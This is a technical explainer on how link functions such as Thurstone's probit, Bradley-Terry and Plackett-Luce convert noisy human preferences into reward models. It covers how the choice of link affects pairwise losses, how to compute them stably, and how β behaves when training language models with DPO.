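# Choosing the link function in reward learning: Thurstone, Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models

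## How a noisy judgement becomes a probability of preference

Reward learning means inferring a numerical measure of quality from people's choices, usually to train a machine-learning system to score well on it. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the conversational style of assistants such as ChatGPT. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) divides the basic pipeline into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model by sampling responses and rating each one with the reward model.

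A labeller reads two summaries, A and B, written in response to the same prompt, a request to summarise an article, and picks A. The choice ranks the summaries but does not score them, and another labeller, or the same one a day later, might have picked B. The reward model must still give each summary a score, called the reward. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns the network's final internal state into that single number. The rewards for A and B are r_A and r_B, and the difference r_A − r_B is the reward gap.

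Fitting rewards to choices requires a link function, an increasing function F that converts a reward gap d into the probability that a labeller picks A. The usual choice is the logistic link of the Bradley-Terry model, F(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which turns a gap of 0 into a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 into 0.73 and a gap of 3 into 0.95. According to Lambert, most preference tuning of language models uses this link. Other functions have the same general shape, including Thurstone's probit, which is older than the Bradley-Terry model.

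### The random-utility model

The standard derivation of a link function starts from a labeller whose impressions fluctuate. Each response has a fixed reward, and on each occasion the labeller perceives that reward plus a random error:

U_A = r_A + ε_A and U_B = r_B + ε_B

The labeller picks the response with the larger sum. This is a random-utility model. "Utility" is the economist's word for what reinforcement learning calls reward, as Koyejo, in *Human Preference Models*, points out to students at Stanford. The labeller picks A when r_A + ε_A exceeds r_B + ε_B, which is the same as saying that ε_B − ε_A falls below r_A − r_B. Therefore

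P(A over B) = F(r_A − r_B)

where F is the distribution function of the noise difference ε_B − ε_A. Choosing a link function thus amounts to choosing a distribution for that difference. If the two errors are independent and share one distribution, their difference is symmetric about zero, so F(0) = 1/2 and F(−d) = 1 − F(d).

Whatever F is, comparisons don't determine the zero or the unit of the reward scale. Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the gaps between rewards, so the zero is arbitrary. Doubling all the rewards and all the errors doesn't change any choice, so the unit depends on how much noise the modeller has assumed.

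Every model of this form also implies a consistent ordering. If labellers pick A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they must pick A over C at least as often as they make either of those choices. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives rock-paper-scissors as a counterexample. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle like this, whichever link function is used.

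### Gaussian noise and Thurstone's law

In 1927 Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, worked out the case of Gaussian noise. He was a psychologist at the University of Chicago, and his examples were lifted weights, shades of grey, handwriting specimens and children's drawings. Each stimulus has a typical impression, its scale value S, around which the observer's momentary impressions scatter with a standard deviation σ that he named the discriminal dispersion. The general law is

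S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two errors in one judgement. The term x₁₂ is the standard normal quantile of the proportion of judgements that favour stimulus 1, so a proportion of 0.75 gives 0.674. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between two correlated normal variables. Dividing the gap S₁ − S₂ by this standard deviation gives x₁₂, and applying the standard normal distribution function Φ to x₁₂ gives the probability of preferring stimulus 1.

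In this general form, the gap alone does not determine the probability of preference. With a gap of 1, both dispersions equal to 1 and no correlation, observers prefer stimulus 1 with probability 0.76. A correlation of 0.5 raises this to 0.84, while a dispersion of 2 for the second stimulus, with no correlation, lowers it to 0.67, so no single function of the gap can serve as the link in all three cases. Thurstone had reasons to expect correlation of either sign. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens at once, which makes the correlation positive, while contrast between the specimens makes the judge's impressions of them diverge, which makes it negative.

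The full law also has too many unknowns, because each new pair adds its own correlation. Thurstone therefore set out five cases with progressively stronger assumptions.

- Case I concerns one observer and a correlation that is constant across pairs. Five specimens are then the minimum, with ten observed proportions to determine nine unknowns.
- Case II extends the law to a group of judges who each compare every pair once.
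- Case III sets the correlation to zero.
- Case IV adds that the dispersions differ only a little, which makes the equations linear.
- Case V makes all the dispersions equal.

With the common dispersion as the unit, Case V becomes S₁ − S₂ = √2·x₁₂. It is the only case in which the probability depends solely on the gap S₁ − S₂, as a reward model with one fixed link requires. Thurstone recommended Case V for "rather coarse scaling" and expected Case IV to be the most useful. For Case II, he thought the normal assumption was safe for a group of judges as long as the group was "not split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of the specimens. This condition matters because most machine-learning applications pool their judges, as Koyejo notes.

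Modern authors usually choose the unit so that the noise difference, rather than each separate error, has variance 1. This removes the √2 and gives the probit link, F(d) = Φ(d), which *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) uses. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) shows that equal correlation between all the errors in Case V changes only the unit, because it acts like a random shift common to every option, which cancels from each comparison.

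Thurstone gave only modest grounds for using the normal curve. He defined his scale as the spacing of stimuli that makes impressions normally distributed, observed that the resulting values agreed closely with the data, and suggested that others try alternatives such as the triangular distribution.

### Gumbel noise and the Bradley-Terry model

One such distribution is the Gumbel, which older papers call the double exponential. Its distribution function is exp(−e^(−x)), it has a longer tail on the right than on the left, and statisticians know it mainly as a limiting law for the largest of many random draws. Suppose ε_A and ε_B are independent Gumbel errors and write d for the gap r_A − r_B. If A's error happens to equal x, then A wins whenever B's error is below x + d. Averaging over x gives

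P(A over B) = ∫ exp(−e^(−x−d)) · e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x)) dx

with the integral running over the whole line. Substituting t = e^(−x) reduces it to the integral of exp(−t(1 + e^(−d))) from t = 0 to infinity, which is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). This is the logistic link. With v = e^r for the "strength" of a response, the same probability is v_A/(v_A + v_B), the form in which statisticians usually write the Bradley-Terry model.

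This formula can also be derived without assuming noise. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) collect about two dozen such derivations in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, including ones based on maximum entropy, sudden-death play-offs and the PageRank algorithm. One of the simplest, by I. J. Good in 1955, requires odds to multiply along a chain. If labellers favour A over B by 3 to 1, and B over C by 3 to 1, they should favour A over C by 9 to 1. Only the Bradley-Terry model satisfies this rule for all triples.

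Any other link F also has a chain rule. If p is the probability of preferring A to B and q that of preferring B to C, the two reward gaps are F⁻¹(p) and F⁻¹(q), and the probability of preferring A to C is F(F⁻¹(p) + F⁻¹(q)). This rule makes links easy to compare because it doesn't depend on the unit of reward. The table applies it to Gaussian noise, Gumbel noise and exponential noise, for which the difference between two noise terms follows a Laplace distribution. Yellott showed that, for pairs, exponential noise reproduces a threshold model of choice that Dawkins had proposed in 1969.

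| Noise on each response | Link F(d) | Model | A over C when p = q = 0.75 | A over C when p = q = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Φ(d) | Thurstone, Case V | 0.911 | 0.995 |
| Gumbel | 1/(1 + e^(−d)) | Bradley-Terry | 0.900 | 0.988 |
| Exponential | 1 − ½e^(−d) for d ≥ 0 | Dawkins threshold | 0.875 | 0.980 |

In the middle of the range, the predictions are within four percentage points of each other, so it takes a lot of data to tell them apart. Yellott reports that all three models fitted Dawkins's pair comparisons very well, and Hamilton and colleagues describe fitted logistic and probit models as "usually very similar". The relative differences are larger in the tails. In the last column, labellers pick C over A about 0.5% of the time under the probit link and 2% under the Laplace link, nearly four times as often.

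### Rankings as repeated choice

Labellers often see more than two responses and put them in order. The Plackett-Luce model treats such a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best response from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step the probability of picking a response is proportional to e^r. For three responses,

P(A, then B, then C) = e^(r_A)/(e^(r_A) + e^(r_B) + e^(r_C)) × e^(r_B)/(e^(r_B) + e^(r_C))

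Under the Plackett-Luce model, if responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the labeller picks A first with probability 0.665 and then B over C with probability 0.731, so the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.486. With only two responses, the product has a single factor, e^(r_A)/(e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)), which is the Bradley-Terry probability. The two models also agree on the probability that one response ranks above another in a longer ranking. Three of the six possible orders of A, B and C put A above B, and their probabilities add up to 0.731, which is the value of the logistic link at a reward gap of 1.

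Gumbel noise also produces this model. A Gumbel error is minus the logarithm of a standard exponential variable Y, so r + ε is the logarithm of v/Y, and the response with the largest sum is the one with the smallest Y/v. Each Y/v is an exponential waiting time with rate v. The probability that a given waiting time is the shortest is its rate divided by the total rate, which is the rule for the top of the ranking. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so once the shortest has ended, the time left on each of the others has the same distribution as at the start, and the same rule governs the next place.

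For a single step, Luce's choice rule gives the probability that someone picks response i from a set as e^(r_i) divided by the sum of e^r over the set. Its characteristic property, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that the odds between two responses do not depend on which others are available.

### What choices reveal about the noise

Gumbel noise yields the logistic link, but so do other noise distributions. Yellott proved that even unlimited pair comparisons do not determine the noise distribution. They do determine the link function up to scale, because two of these models allow the same sets of pairwise probabilities only if their noise differences have the same distribution up to scale. However, many noise distributions can produce the same distribution of differences. In Fourier terms, the distribution of the difference between two independent draws of noise depends only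 on the amplitude of each frequency in the noise distribution, so pair comparisons cannot distinguish noise distributions that differ only in phase.

The simplest example is a Gumbel distribution reversed left to right. The difference of two reversed errors is still logistic, so a labeller with such errors follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly on every pair. The two kinds of noise give different results with three responses. If the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the highest-reward response is the top choice with probability 0.665 under Gumbel noise and 0.702 under reversed Gumbel noise. There are also less obvious examples. Yellott cites one whose Fourier transform fills a printed page, and remarks that nobody would be tempted to build a theory of choice on it. Gaussian noise has no such alternatives. Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that if the difference of two independent errors is normal, both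 errors must be normal, so accepting the probit link for pairs means accepting Gaussian noise.

Choices among three or more options remove the ambiguity for Luce's rule. Yellott's central theorem shows that, among errors that are independent and identically distributed across options, only Gumbel errors yield Luce's rule in experiments that offer every pair and the triple from a set of at least three options. He had also conjectured that three options would be enough to identify any other noise distribution. Yellott (1978) disproved this in *On a functional equation related to Thurstone models*, using two rippled densities that no experiment with three options can distinguish. The Gumbel theorem still holds because its proof requires only that the Fourier transform of the noise is never zero, which is true for the Gumbel but not for the rippled densities.

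The 1977 paper also gives a reason to consider Gumbel noise natural. If a person chooses between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then between ten identical cups of each, it seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should be the same both times. Among random-utility models with independent, identically distributed errors, only those with Gumbel noise guarantee this. The largest of k Gumbel errors also has a Gumbel distribution, shifted by log k, and since the shift is the same for every drink, the probabilities don't change. This condition is weaker than Luce's axiom, but whether it suits a labeller comparing responses is an empirical question.

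In reward learning, a logistic link on pairs therefore assumes less than it appears to. It requires the difference between two errors to follow a logistic distribution, but it does not determine the distribution of the errors themselves. Training on rankings with the Plackett-Luce model adds the assumption that the errors are Gumbel, provided they are independent and identically distributed.

### How the models came together

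Thurstone's law dates from 1927, and a year later the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published what is now called the Bradley-Terry model as a way of rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Duncan Luce derived the same formula from his axiom about choice in 1959, and included a table showing that its predictions for pairs were almost identical to those of Thurstone's Case V. By 1965 Eric Holman and Anthony Marley had found that Thurstone's scheme becomes Luce's when the noise is Gumbel. Daniel McFadden brought the resulting model into econometrics in 1974, and Robin Plackett's paper on rankings followed in 1975. There has never been a standard answer to which of the two traditions to choose. Hamilton recalls that when a listener at his first conference as a doctoral student asked why she should prefer Bradley-Terry to Thurstone, he mumbled something about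 simplicity.

### From rewards to a policy

In RLHF the rewards are a means to an end, which is a policy: the probabilities π(y) with which the language model produces each response y to a given prompt. Developers usually start from a reference policy π_ref, the model as it stood before this stage, and look for the policy that maximises

expected reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part, and the coefficient λ > 0 sets the price of departure. The maximiser is the KL-regularised policy, and it has a closed form:

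π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/λ) over all responses. To see why, replace r(y) in the objective by λ log(π_λ(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ log Z, which is the same formula rearranged. The objective becomes λ log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π_λ). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π_λ.

Under this formula, the policy depends on the size of each reward gap as well as its sign. The odds of producing A rather than B are the reference policy's odds multiplied by e^((r_A − r_B)/λ). With λ = 0.1, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and a gap of 1.2 by about 163,000. Modestly different estimates of a reward gap can therefore lead to very different behaviour.

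Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the closed form to skip the separate reward model. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, set out the steps, writing β for λ. Solving the formula for the reward and subtracting makes Z cancel:

r_A − r_B = λ log(π_λ(A)/π_ref(A)) − λ log(π_λ(B)/π_ref(B))

DPO replaces the reward gap in the logistic link with the right-hand side, then adjusts the language model until the resulting probabilities fit the labellers' choices. It still uses a link function, but no reward model. Tang and Feng observe that other choice models can replace Bradley-Terry here, each giving a different training method.

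Both routes from comparisons to a policy therefore use the link. If labellers pick A over B 75% of the time, the reward gap is 1.10 under the logistic link and 0.67 under the probit link. If they pick A 99% of the time, the gaps are 4.60 and 2.33. Part of this difference is only in units, and a developer can absorb it by changing λ. But the ratio between the two gaps rises from 1.63 to 1.98, so no change of unit removes the difference entirely. When does the choice of F change the order of the rewards a system learns from the same comparisons, their sizes, or the resulting policy?

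## Writing the pairwise loss and matching the scales

The link function affects training through the loss, the quantity that the optimiser reduces. Developers fit a reward model by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting its parameters until the labellers' actual choices become as probable as possible. For a single comparison, let d be the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. The model gives the observed choice a probability of F(d), and the loss is

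L(d) = −log F(d)

averaged over all the comparisons in the dataset. A choice with a predicted probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105, a coin flip has a loss of 0.693, and a choice with a predicted probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.605.

### The pull of a comparison

Let f be the density of the noise difference, which is the derivative of F. The gradient of the loss is then

dL/dd = −f(d)/F(d)

Because of the minus sign, gradient descent always raises the reward of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, both in proportion to f(d)/F(d), which is called the pull of the comparison. The chain rule carries these changes back to the network's weights. Changing the link function while keeping the rest of the training setup fixed affects only how the pull depends on d.

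For the logistic link, the loss and the pull are

L(d) = log(1 + e^(−d)) and f(d)/F(d) = 1/(1 + e^d)

The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the reward difference has a magnitude equal to the probability the model gave to the option the labeller rejected. This is close to 0 when the model strongly predicts the labeller's choice, 0.5 when the two rewards are equal, and close to 1 when the model strongly predicts the other option.

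For the probit link, with φ for the standard normal density,

L(d) = −log Φ(d) and f(d)/F(d) = φ(d)/Φ(d)

At a gap of zero this pull is √(2/π), or 0.798, and it has no upper limit.

Both pulls are positive at every d, so the loss for a single comparison has no minimum and keeps falling as the gap widens. With many votes on the same pair, the votes for the other response would stop the gap from growing, but reward models are rarely trained on such data. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modeling with the public "arena" rankings of chatbots, where 130 language models were compared more than 1.7 million times, with over 26,000 comparisons for each model. A typical preference dataset has N/2 comparisons for N responses, so each response appears once. The gaps stay finite only because all the comparisons share one set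 of weights and training stops at some point. The fitted rewards therefore depend on how the pull changes with the gap, as well as on the labels.

### Why the two links have different units

With a noise scale s, the probability of preferring A to B is F((r_A − r_B)/s), so comparisons determine only the ratio of the reward gap to s. Sun and colleagues interpret the noise as differences between labellers. In their account, each labeller chooses deterministically between two biased valuations, and the choice looks random only because the labeller is drawn at random from a population. The scale s then measures how widely the labellers' biases vary. Sun and colleagues note that the modeller can absorb s into the rewards.

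Most implementations do so by setting s = 1. This gives the logistic and probit links different units, because the standard logistic distribution is wider than the standard normal. A gap of 1 gives a probability of 0.731 and a loss of 0.313 under the logistic link, and a probability of 0.841 and a loss of 0.173 under the probit link. The lower loss is not evidence for the probit, since a logistic model would match it by multiplying the gap by 1.67. For the same reason, an average gap of 2 in one reward model can't be compared directly with an average gap of 1.2 in another if they use different links.

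Three constants are in common use for converting probit units to logistic units. Each makes a different feature of the two curves agree.

| Logistic units per probit unit | What the constant equates | Largest difference in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.596, or √(8/π) | The slopes at a gap of zero | 0.018 |
| 1.702 | The curves as a whole, by minimising their largest difference | 0.0095 |
| 1.814, or π/√3 | The variances of the noise difference | 0.023 |

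The first constant is the ratio of the two densities at zero, 0.399 for the normal and 0.25 for the logistic. It is the right choice at the start of training, when all gaps are near zero. The third is the standard deviation of the standard logistic distribution. Matching standard deviations gives the worst fit of the three, because much of the logistic distribution's variance comes from its tails. The best constant for comparing predicted probabilities is 1.702, which keeps the curves within one percentage point of each other everywhere.

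The two links can imply quite different rewards even when their probabilities stay within one percentage point of each other. The next table shows the reward gap each link needs to produce a given preference probability.

| Probability | Logistic gap | Probit gap | Probit gap × 1.702 | Logistic gap ÷ probit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.405 | 0.253 | 0.431 | 1.60 |
| 0.75 | 1.099 | 0.674 | 1.148 | 1.63 |
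| 0.9 | 2.197 | 1.282 | 2.181 | 1.71 |
| 0.99 | 4.595 | 2.326 | 3.959 | 1.98 |
| 0.999 | 6.907 | 3.090 | 5.260 | 2.24 |

Up to a probability of 0.9, the converted gaps differ by at most 0.05. At 0.99 the probit gap is 14% smaller than the logistic one, and at 0.999 it is 24% smaller. The links differ more in how often they predict that labellers will pick the worse response. At a gap of 4.595, the logistic link predicts this once in 100 comparisons, and the rescaled probit predicts it once in about 290. At a gap of 6.907, the predictions are once in 1,000 and once in about 40,000.

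The last column helps check a pair of fitted models. If a developer trains both on the same data and plots the logistic gaps against the probit gaps, the difference in units alone would produce a slope between 1.6 and 1.7 when most preferences are moderate. A curve that steepens towards the ends shows a real difference between the links, but doesn't by itself show that they order the responses differently.

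Losses can be compared across links once each link has its own best scale. To set the scale, a developer can multiply all of a trained model's reward gaps by one constant, chosen on a separate set of comparisons, before computing the loss on test data. The remaining difference in average loss then reflects the shape of the link and the rewards it produced, not the choice of unit.

### Misranked and mislabelled pairs

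The two losses differ most on misranked pairs, where the model gives the rejected response the higher reward. As d becomes very negative, the logistic loss approaches −d and its pull approaches 1. Kruzhilov (2026) points out in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* that the probit loss grows like d²/2 and its pull grows like −d. The table puts both links on the logistic scale by using Φ(d/1.702) for the probit.

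| Gap d | Logistic loss | Probit loss | Logistic pull | Probit pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 8.00 | 13.55 | 1.00 | 2.88 |
| −4 | 4.02 | 4.67 | 0.98 | 1.58 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 2.12 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.015 |

The links are nearly interchangeable for reward differences between −2 and 2. At −4, however, the gradient magnitude is 0.98 under the logistic link and 1.58 under the probit, and at −8 the probit's is almost three times the logistic link's.

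If the label is right, a strong pull corrects a bad mistake quickly. If the labeller clicked the wrong button, it pulls the model away from a correct ranking, and the pull is stronger the more clearly one response is better. Suppose a model gives a gap of 4 to each of 100 similar pairs, and one of the labels is wrong. Under the logistic link, the 99 correct labels widen the gap with a total pull of 1.78 and the wrong one narrows it with a pull of 0.98, so the gap grows until it settles at 4.60. Under the rescaled probit, the pulls are 1.48 and 1.58, so the gap shrinks to 3.96. These final gaps are the entries for a probability of 0.99 in the earlier table. The probit treats a label that contradicts a wide gap as stronger evidence that the gap is too wide, which is correct if the noise is Gaussian but wrong if the labeller clicked the wrong button.

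Misranked pairs are common in real datasets. Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, scored a preference dataset with the reward model that had been trained on it, and found that the rejected response had the higher reward in about 25% of the pairs. They discarded those pairs before the next stage of their method. The figure combines wrong labels, honest disagreement between labellers and failures of the reward model, and it does not show how wide the gaps were. However, their method treats rewards between −2 and 2 as normal, based on the rewards they observed. If most rewards are in that range, most gaps are between −4 and 4, and only a small share of pairs have gaps wide enough for the pulls to differ greatly. Those few pairs may still include some of the worst labelling errors, because the model is likely to disagree confidently with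 the label when an easy pair is mislabelled.

### Computing the probit loss

Computing Φ(d) and then taking its logarithm also fails numerically on badly misranked pairs, which fall in the left tail of the probit link. The usual formula is Φ(d) = ½(1 + erf(d/√2)), where erf is the error function. When d is very negative, erf(d/√2) is so close to −1 that the sum rounds to zero. The loss then becomes infinite, and a single pair can ruin the update for the whole batch.

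In single precision, this happens at a probit gap of about −5.5 (−9.4 in logistic units). In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language model training, it happens at about −3.1 (−5.3 in logistic units). An early reward model could easily produce a gap of that size on an unusual pair.

The remedy is to compute the logarithm directly. With erfcx(x) for e^(x²) times the complementary error function 1 − erf(x), a function that numerical libraries evaluate without loss of precision for large x,

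log Φ(d) = −d²/2 + log(½ erfcx(−d/√2))

The large term d²/2 is now separate, and the remaining logarithm changes slowly. The pull has an equally safe form, √(2/π)/erfcx(−d/√2). SciPy and PyTorch both provide log Φ(d) as log_ndtr. Clipping Φ(d) at a small positive number is a poor substitute because it sets the gradient to zero on the pairs that should have the strongest pull.

The logistic loss has a milder version of the problem, since e^(−d) overflows when d is very negative. Writing the loss as max(−d, 0) + log(1 + e^(−|d|)) prevents the overflow, and every major library has this built in under a name such as "logsigmoid" or "softplus".

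### The two roles of β in DPO

In direct preference optimisation, the unit of reward also affects the speed of training. The DPO loss is −log F(βΔ), where the margin Δ is the change in the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one, relative to the reference policy. Kruzhilov shows that β, which developers usually think of as the strength of the KL penalty, equals the penalty coefficient λ divided by the noise scale s, and that comparisons can determine only this ratio. Developers therefore cannot use a sweep over β to distinguish a weaker penalty from noisier labellers.

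The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin is

−β · f(βΔ)/F(βΔ)

so β appears in two places. Inside F and f it determines how large a margin counts as a confident preference. In front it multiplies the size of every update. Kruzhilov derives this for any link with a positive density on the whole line and a finite mean, including the probit. At the start of training Δ is zero, so the gradient has size 0.5β under the logistic link and 0.798β under the probit.

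If β only set the KL penalty, a smaller β would let the policy move further from the reference. Kruzhilov tested this by training the open-weight language model Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, a public dataset of human preferences. The runs used the logistic link, plain stochastic gradient descent and one fixed learning rate. The table gives the KL divergence from the reference policy per token, measured on held-out data at the point where each run predicted the preferences best.

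| β | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0025 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL per token | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

In the table, the policy moved furthest when β was between 0.0025 and 0.003. Above that range, a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference, as usually expected. Below it, the updates are too weak to move the policy. The initial gradients confirm this cause, since their size was proportional to β to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of β.

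A simple model explains the peak. Suppose that a pair stops contributing once its gradient falls below a tolerance τ, which stands for gradient noise and the limited length of the run. Setting β/(1 + e^(βΔ)) equal to τ gives the margin at which training stops,

Δ* = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1)

If β is below 2τ, the gradient starts below the tolerance and the policy barely moves. As β increases past 2τ, Δ* rises to a maximum at β ≈ 4.6τ and then declines. Kruzhilov estimated τ at about 0.0006 from the position of the peak, and fitting the whole curve of average margins gave 0.00064. Since both estimates use the same runs, their agreement shows only that the curve has the predicted shape.

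Repeating the calculation with the probit gradient lowers both values. The updates become too weak below 1.25τ instead of 2τ, and the peak moves from 4.6τ to about 2.9τ. With τ = 0.0006, a run at β = 0.001 would stall in the dead zone under the logistic link but learn under the probit. A developer who changed only the link at that β might credit Gaussian noise with an improvement that came from larger steps. At β = 0.003 the comparison could mislead in the other direction, because the logistic run would be near its peak and the probit run already past its own.

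Comparing a probit run with a logistic run at the same β and learning rate is therefore unfair. Dividing β by 1.702 for the probit run makes its predicted probabilities roughly match the logistic ones and reduces its initial gradient to 0.469β, within about 6% of the logistic value. Under plain gradient descent, a slightly higher learning rate removes the remaining difference. Tuning β and the learning rate separately for each link, then comparing policies at the same KL divergence from the reference, is safer still.

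Most developers train with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which almost completely cancels a constant multiplier. Kruzhilov calculates that this cancellation hides the effect of β on update size for β between 0.01 and 0.2, the usual range for DPO, and fails only when β is so small that the gradients are comparable to the tiny constant AdamW adds to avoid division by zero. But AdamW does not remove the β inside the link. With β unchanged, a probit run still reaches a given moderate probability at about 60% of the logistic run's margin, so the conversion is needed with either optimiser.

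The DPO loss is not a reliable guide to any of this, because it depends only on the product βΔ. Kruzhilov trained the same model on another preference dataset, UltraFeedback, with β = 0.01 in one run and β = 0.02 with half the learning rate in the other. After the first pass through the data, the validation losses never differed by more than 0.005, yet the policy trained with β = 0.01 was about three to four times as far from the reference in KL. The two policies' win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges the answers, differed by about 14 percentage points. On a third dataset, the losses of two such runs differed by up to 0.03 early in training, so the losses often match closely, but not always.

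His remedy is to divide the loss by β, and to subtract a constant so that it is zero at a margin of zero:

(−log F(βΔ) − log 2)/β

This loss has the same minimiser as the original for any β above zero, but β no longer multiplies the gradient. The change makes runs easier to compare, but it isn't meant to produce better policies. Across eight pairs of runs on HelpSteer3 with matched learning rates, Kruzhilov found no significant difference in test scores. His experiments used models of up to about 4 billion parameters, but the argument for the probit is based on the gradient formula, which does not depend on model size.

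### Heavy tails and random answers

A modeller can also choose a link that allows for more extreme upsets. Laplace noise in the comparison gives F(d) = ½e^d for negative d. The loss is log 2 − d, so the pull is exactly 1 on every misranked pair, whether the gap is −0.1 or −10. This pull differs from the logistic pull mainly near zero, where the logistic pull changes smoothly.

Student's t-distribution goes further, with a tail probability that falls as a power of the distance, like |d|^(−ν) for ν degrees of freedom. The loss therefore grows only like ν log|d|, and the pull declines like ν/|d|. With three degrees of freedom and its own unit of reward, the pull is 0.74 at a gap of zero, rises to 1.06 just below −1, and falls to 0.65 at −4 and 0.36 at −8. Badly misranked pairs thus lose influence as the gap becomes more negative, which protects the model against wrong labels but also slows the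 correction of its own worst errors. The loss is also no longer convex in the gap.

A lapse rate describes careless answers more directly. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, an early and influential work on RLHF, people watched pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the better one. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) combines the logistic link with the assumption that 10% of answers are uniformly random. With a lapse rate ε, the link becomes

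P = (1 − ε) · F(d) + ε/2

For ε = 0.1 the probability stays between 0.05 and 0.95. It is bounded because a distracted person presses the wrong key on easy pairs as well as hard ones, so the error rate should not fall to zero as the gap grows, as it does with the plain logistic and probit links.

A 10% lapse rate caps the loss for one comparison at −log 0.05, or 3.00, and makes the pull vanish in the left tail. Under the logistic link, the pull at a gap of −4 drops from 0.98 to 0.24, and at −8 it is below 0.01. Under the rescaled probit, the pull at −4 drops from 1.58 to 0.23. The pull on badly misranked pairs is therefore almost the same under both links, and adding a lapse rate protects against labelling errors more than switching between Gaussian and logistic noise does. The added constant also keeps the logarithm finite, which removes the numerical problem with log Φ.

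Allowing for lapses exaggerates strong preferences in the fitted rewards if the assumed lapse rate is higher than the true one. If labellers pick A over B 90% of the time, the logistic gap is 2.20 without lapses and 2.83 with them, because some of the contrary votes are treated as careless. At 94% the gaps are 2.75 and 4.49, and at 95% the gap with lapses is infinite.

Label smoothing, which appears in a DPO variant called cDPO, has a different effect although the motive is similar. It keeps the logistic link and treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε, so the loss becomes

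−(1 − ε) log F(d) − ε log F(−d)

The label-smoothed loss for each pair is lowest at the gap d where F(d) = 1 − ε. For ε = 0.1 this minimum is at d = 2.20, and above it the gradient pushes the gap back down. A misranked pair at d = −4 still has a gradient of magnitude 0.88, close to the ordinary logistic value. Label smoothing therefore limits how confident the model becomes on pairs it ranks correctly but, unlike a lapse rate, does little to limit the influence of pairs it ranks against the label.

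### Losses in current use

Published reward-model recipes from 2025 and 2026 overwhelmingly use the plain logistic loss, with a noise scale of 1 and no lapse rate. Lochab and Zhang give it as the standard objective and start from reward models trained with it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes it as the common choice for reward models that output a single score. It lists about ten such systems, including Skywork-Reward and InternLM2-Reward, and says they improve the data and the surrounding framework but keep the logistic loss at the core. *Steered Not Stirred* (October 2026) calls the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models pervasive in language-model post-training.

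The logistic loss is also used for reward models that write out their reasoning before they judge. Preference data contain no such reasoning, so the predicted probability must be averaged over all the reasoning the model might write. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) derives a method for training these models from the Bradley-Terry likelihood. One factor in its gradient is large when the predicted probability of the human choice is low, and it plays the same role as the pull in an ordinary reward model.

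Developers have tried to modify the loss, but Lambert finds that no single variant has become best practice. His main example is the margin loss of Llama 2, an open-weight language model from Meta, which uses labellers' ratings of how much better the chosen response is:

L = −log F(d − m)

with the logistic F and a margin m that grows with the strength of the preference. If labellers score one response 5 and the other 2, m might be 3. The pull at a gap of zero then rises from 0.5 to 0.95, and it stays above 0.5 until the gap exceeds 3. The result is no longer a link function in the sense of a random-utility model, because at equal rewards the formula gives each response a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.5. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after it brought diminishing improvements at larger scale.

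Evidence about how people judge text does little to explain why the logistic loss dominates. Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for the logistic over the normal curve to better empirical fit and mathematical convenience, and the works they cite for this are about rating chess players. The logistic loss is convenient because it takes little compute, is numerically stable, and has a bounded gradient with respect to the reward difference.

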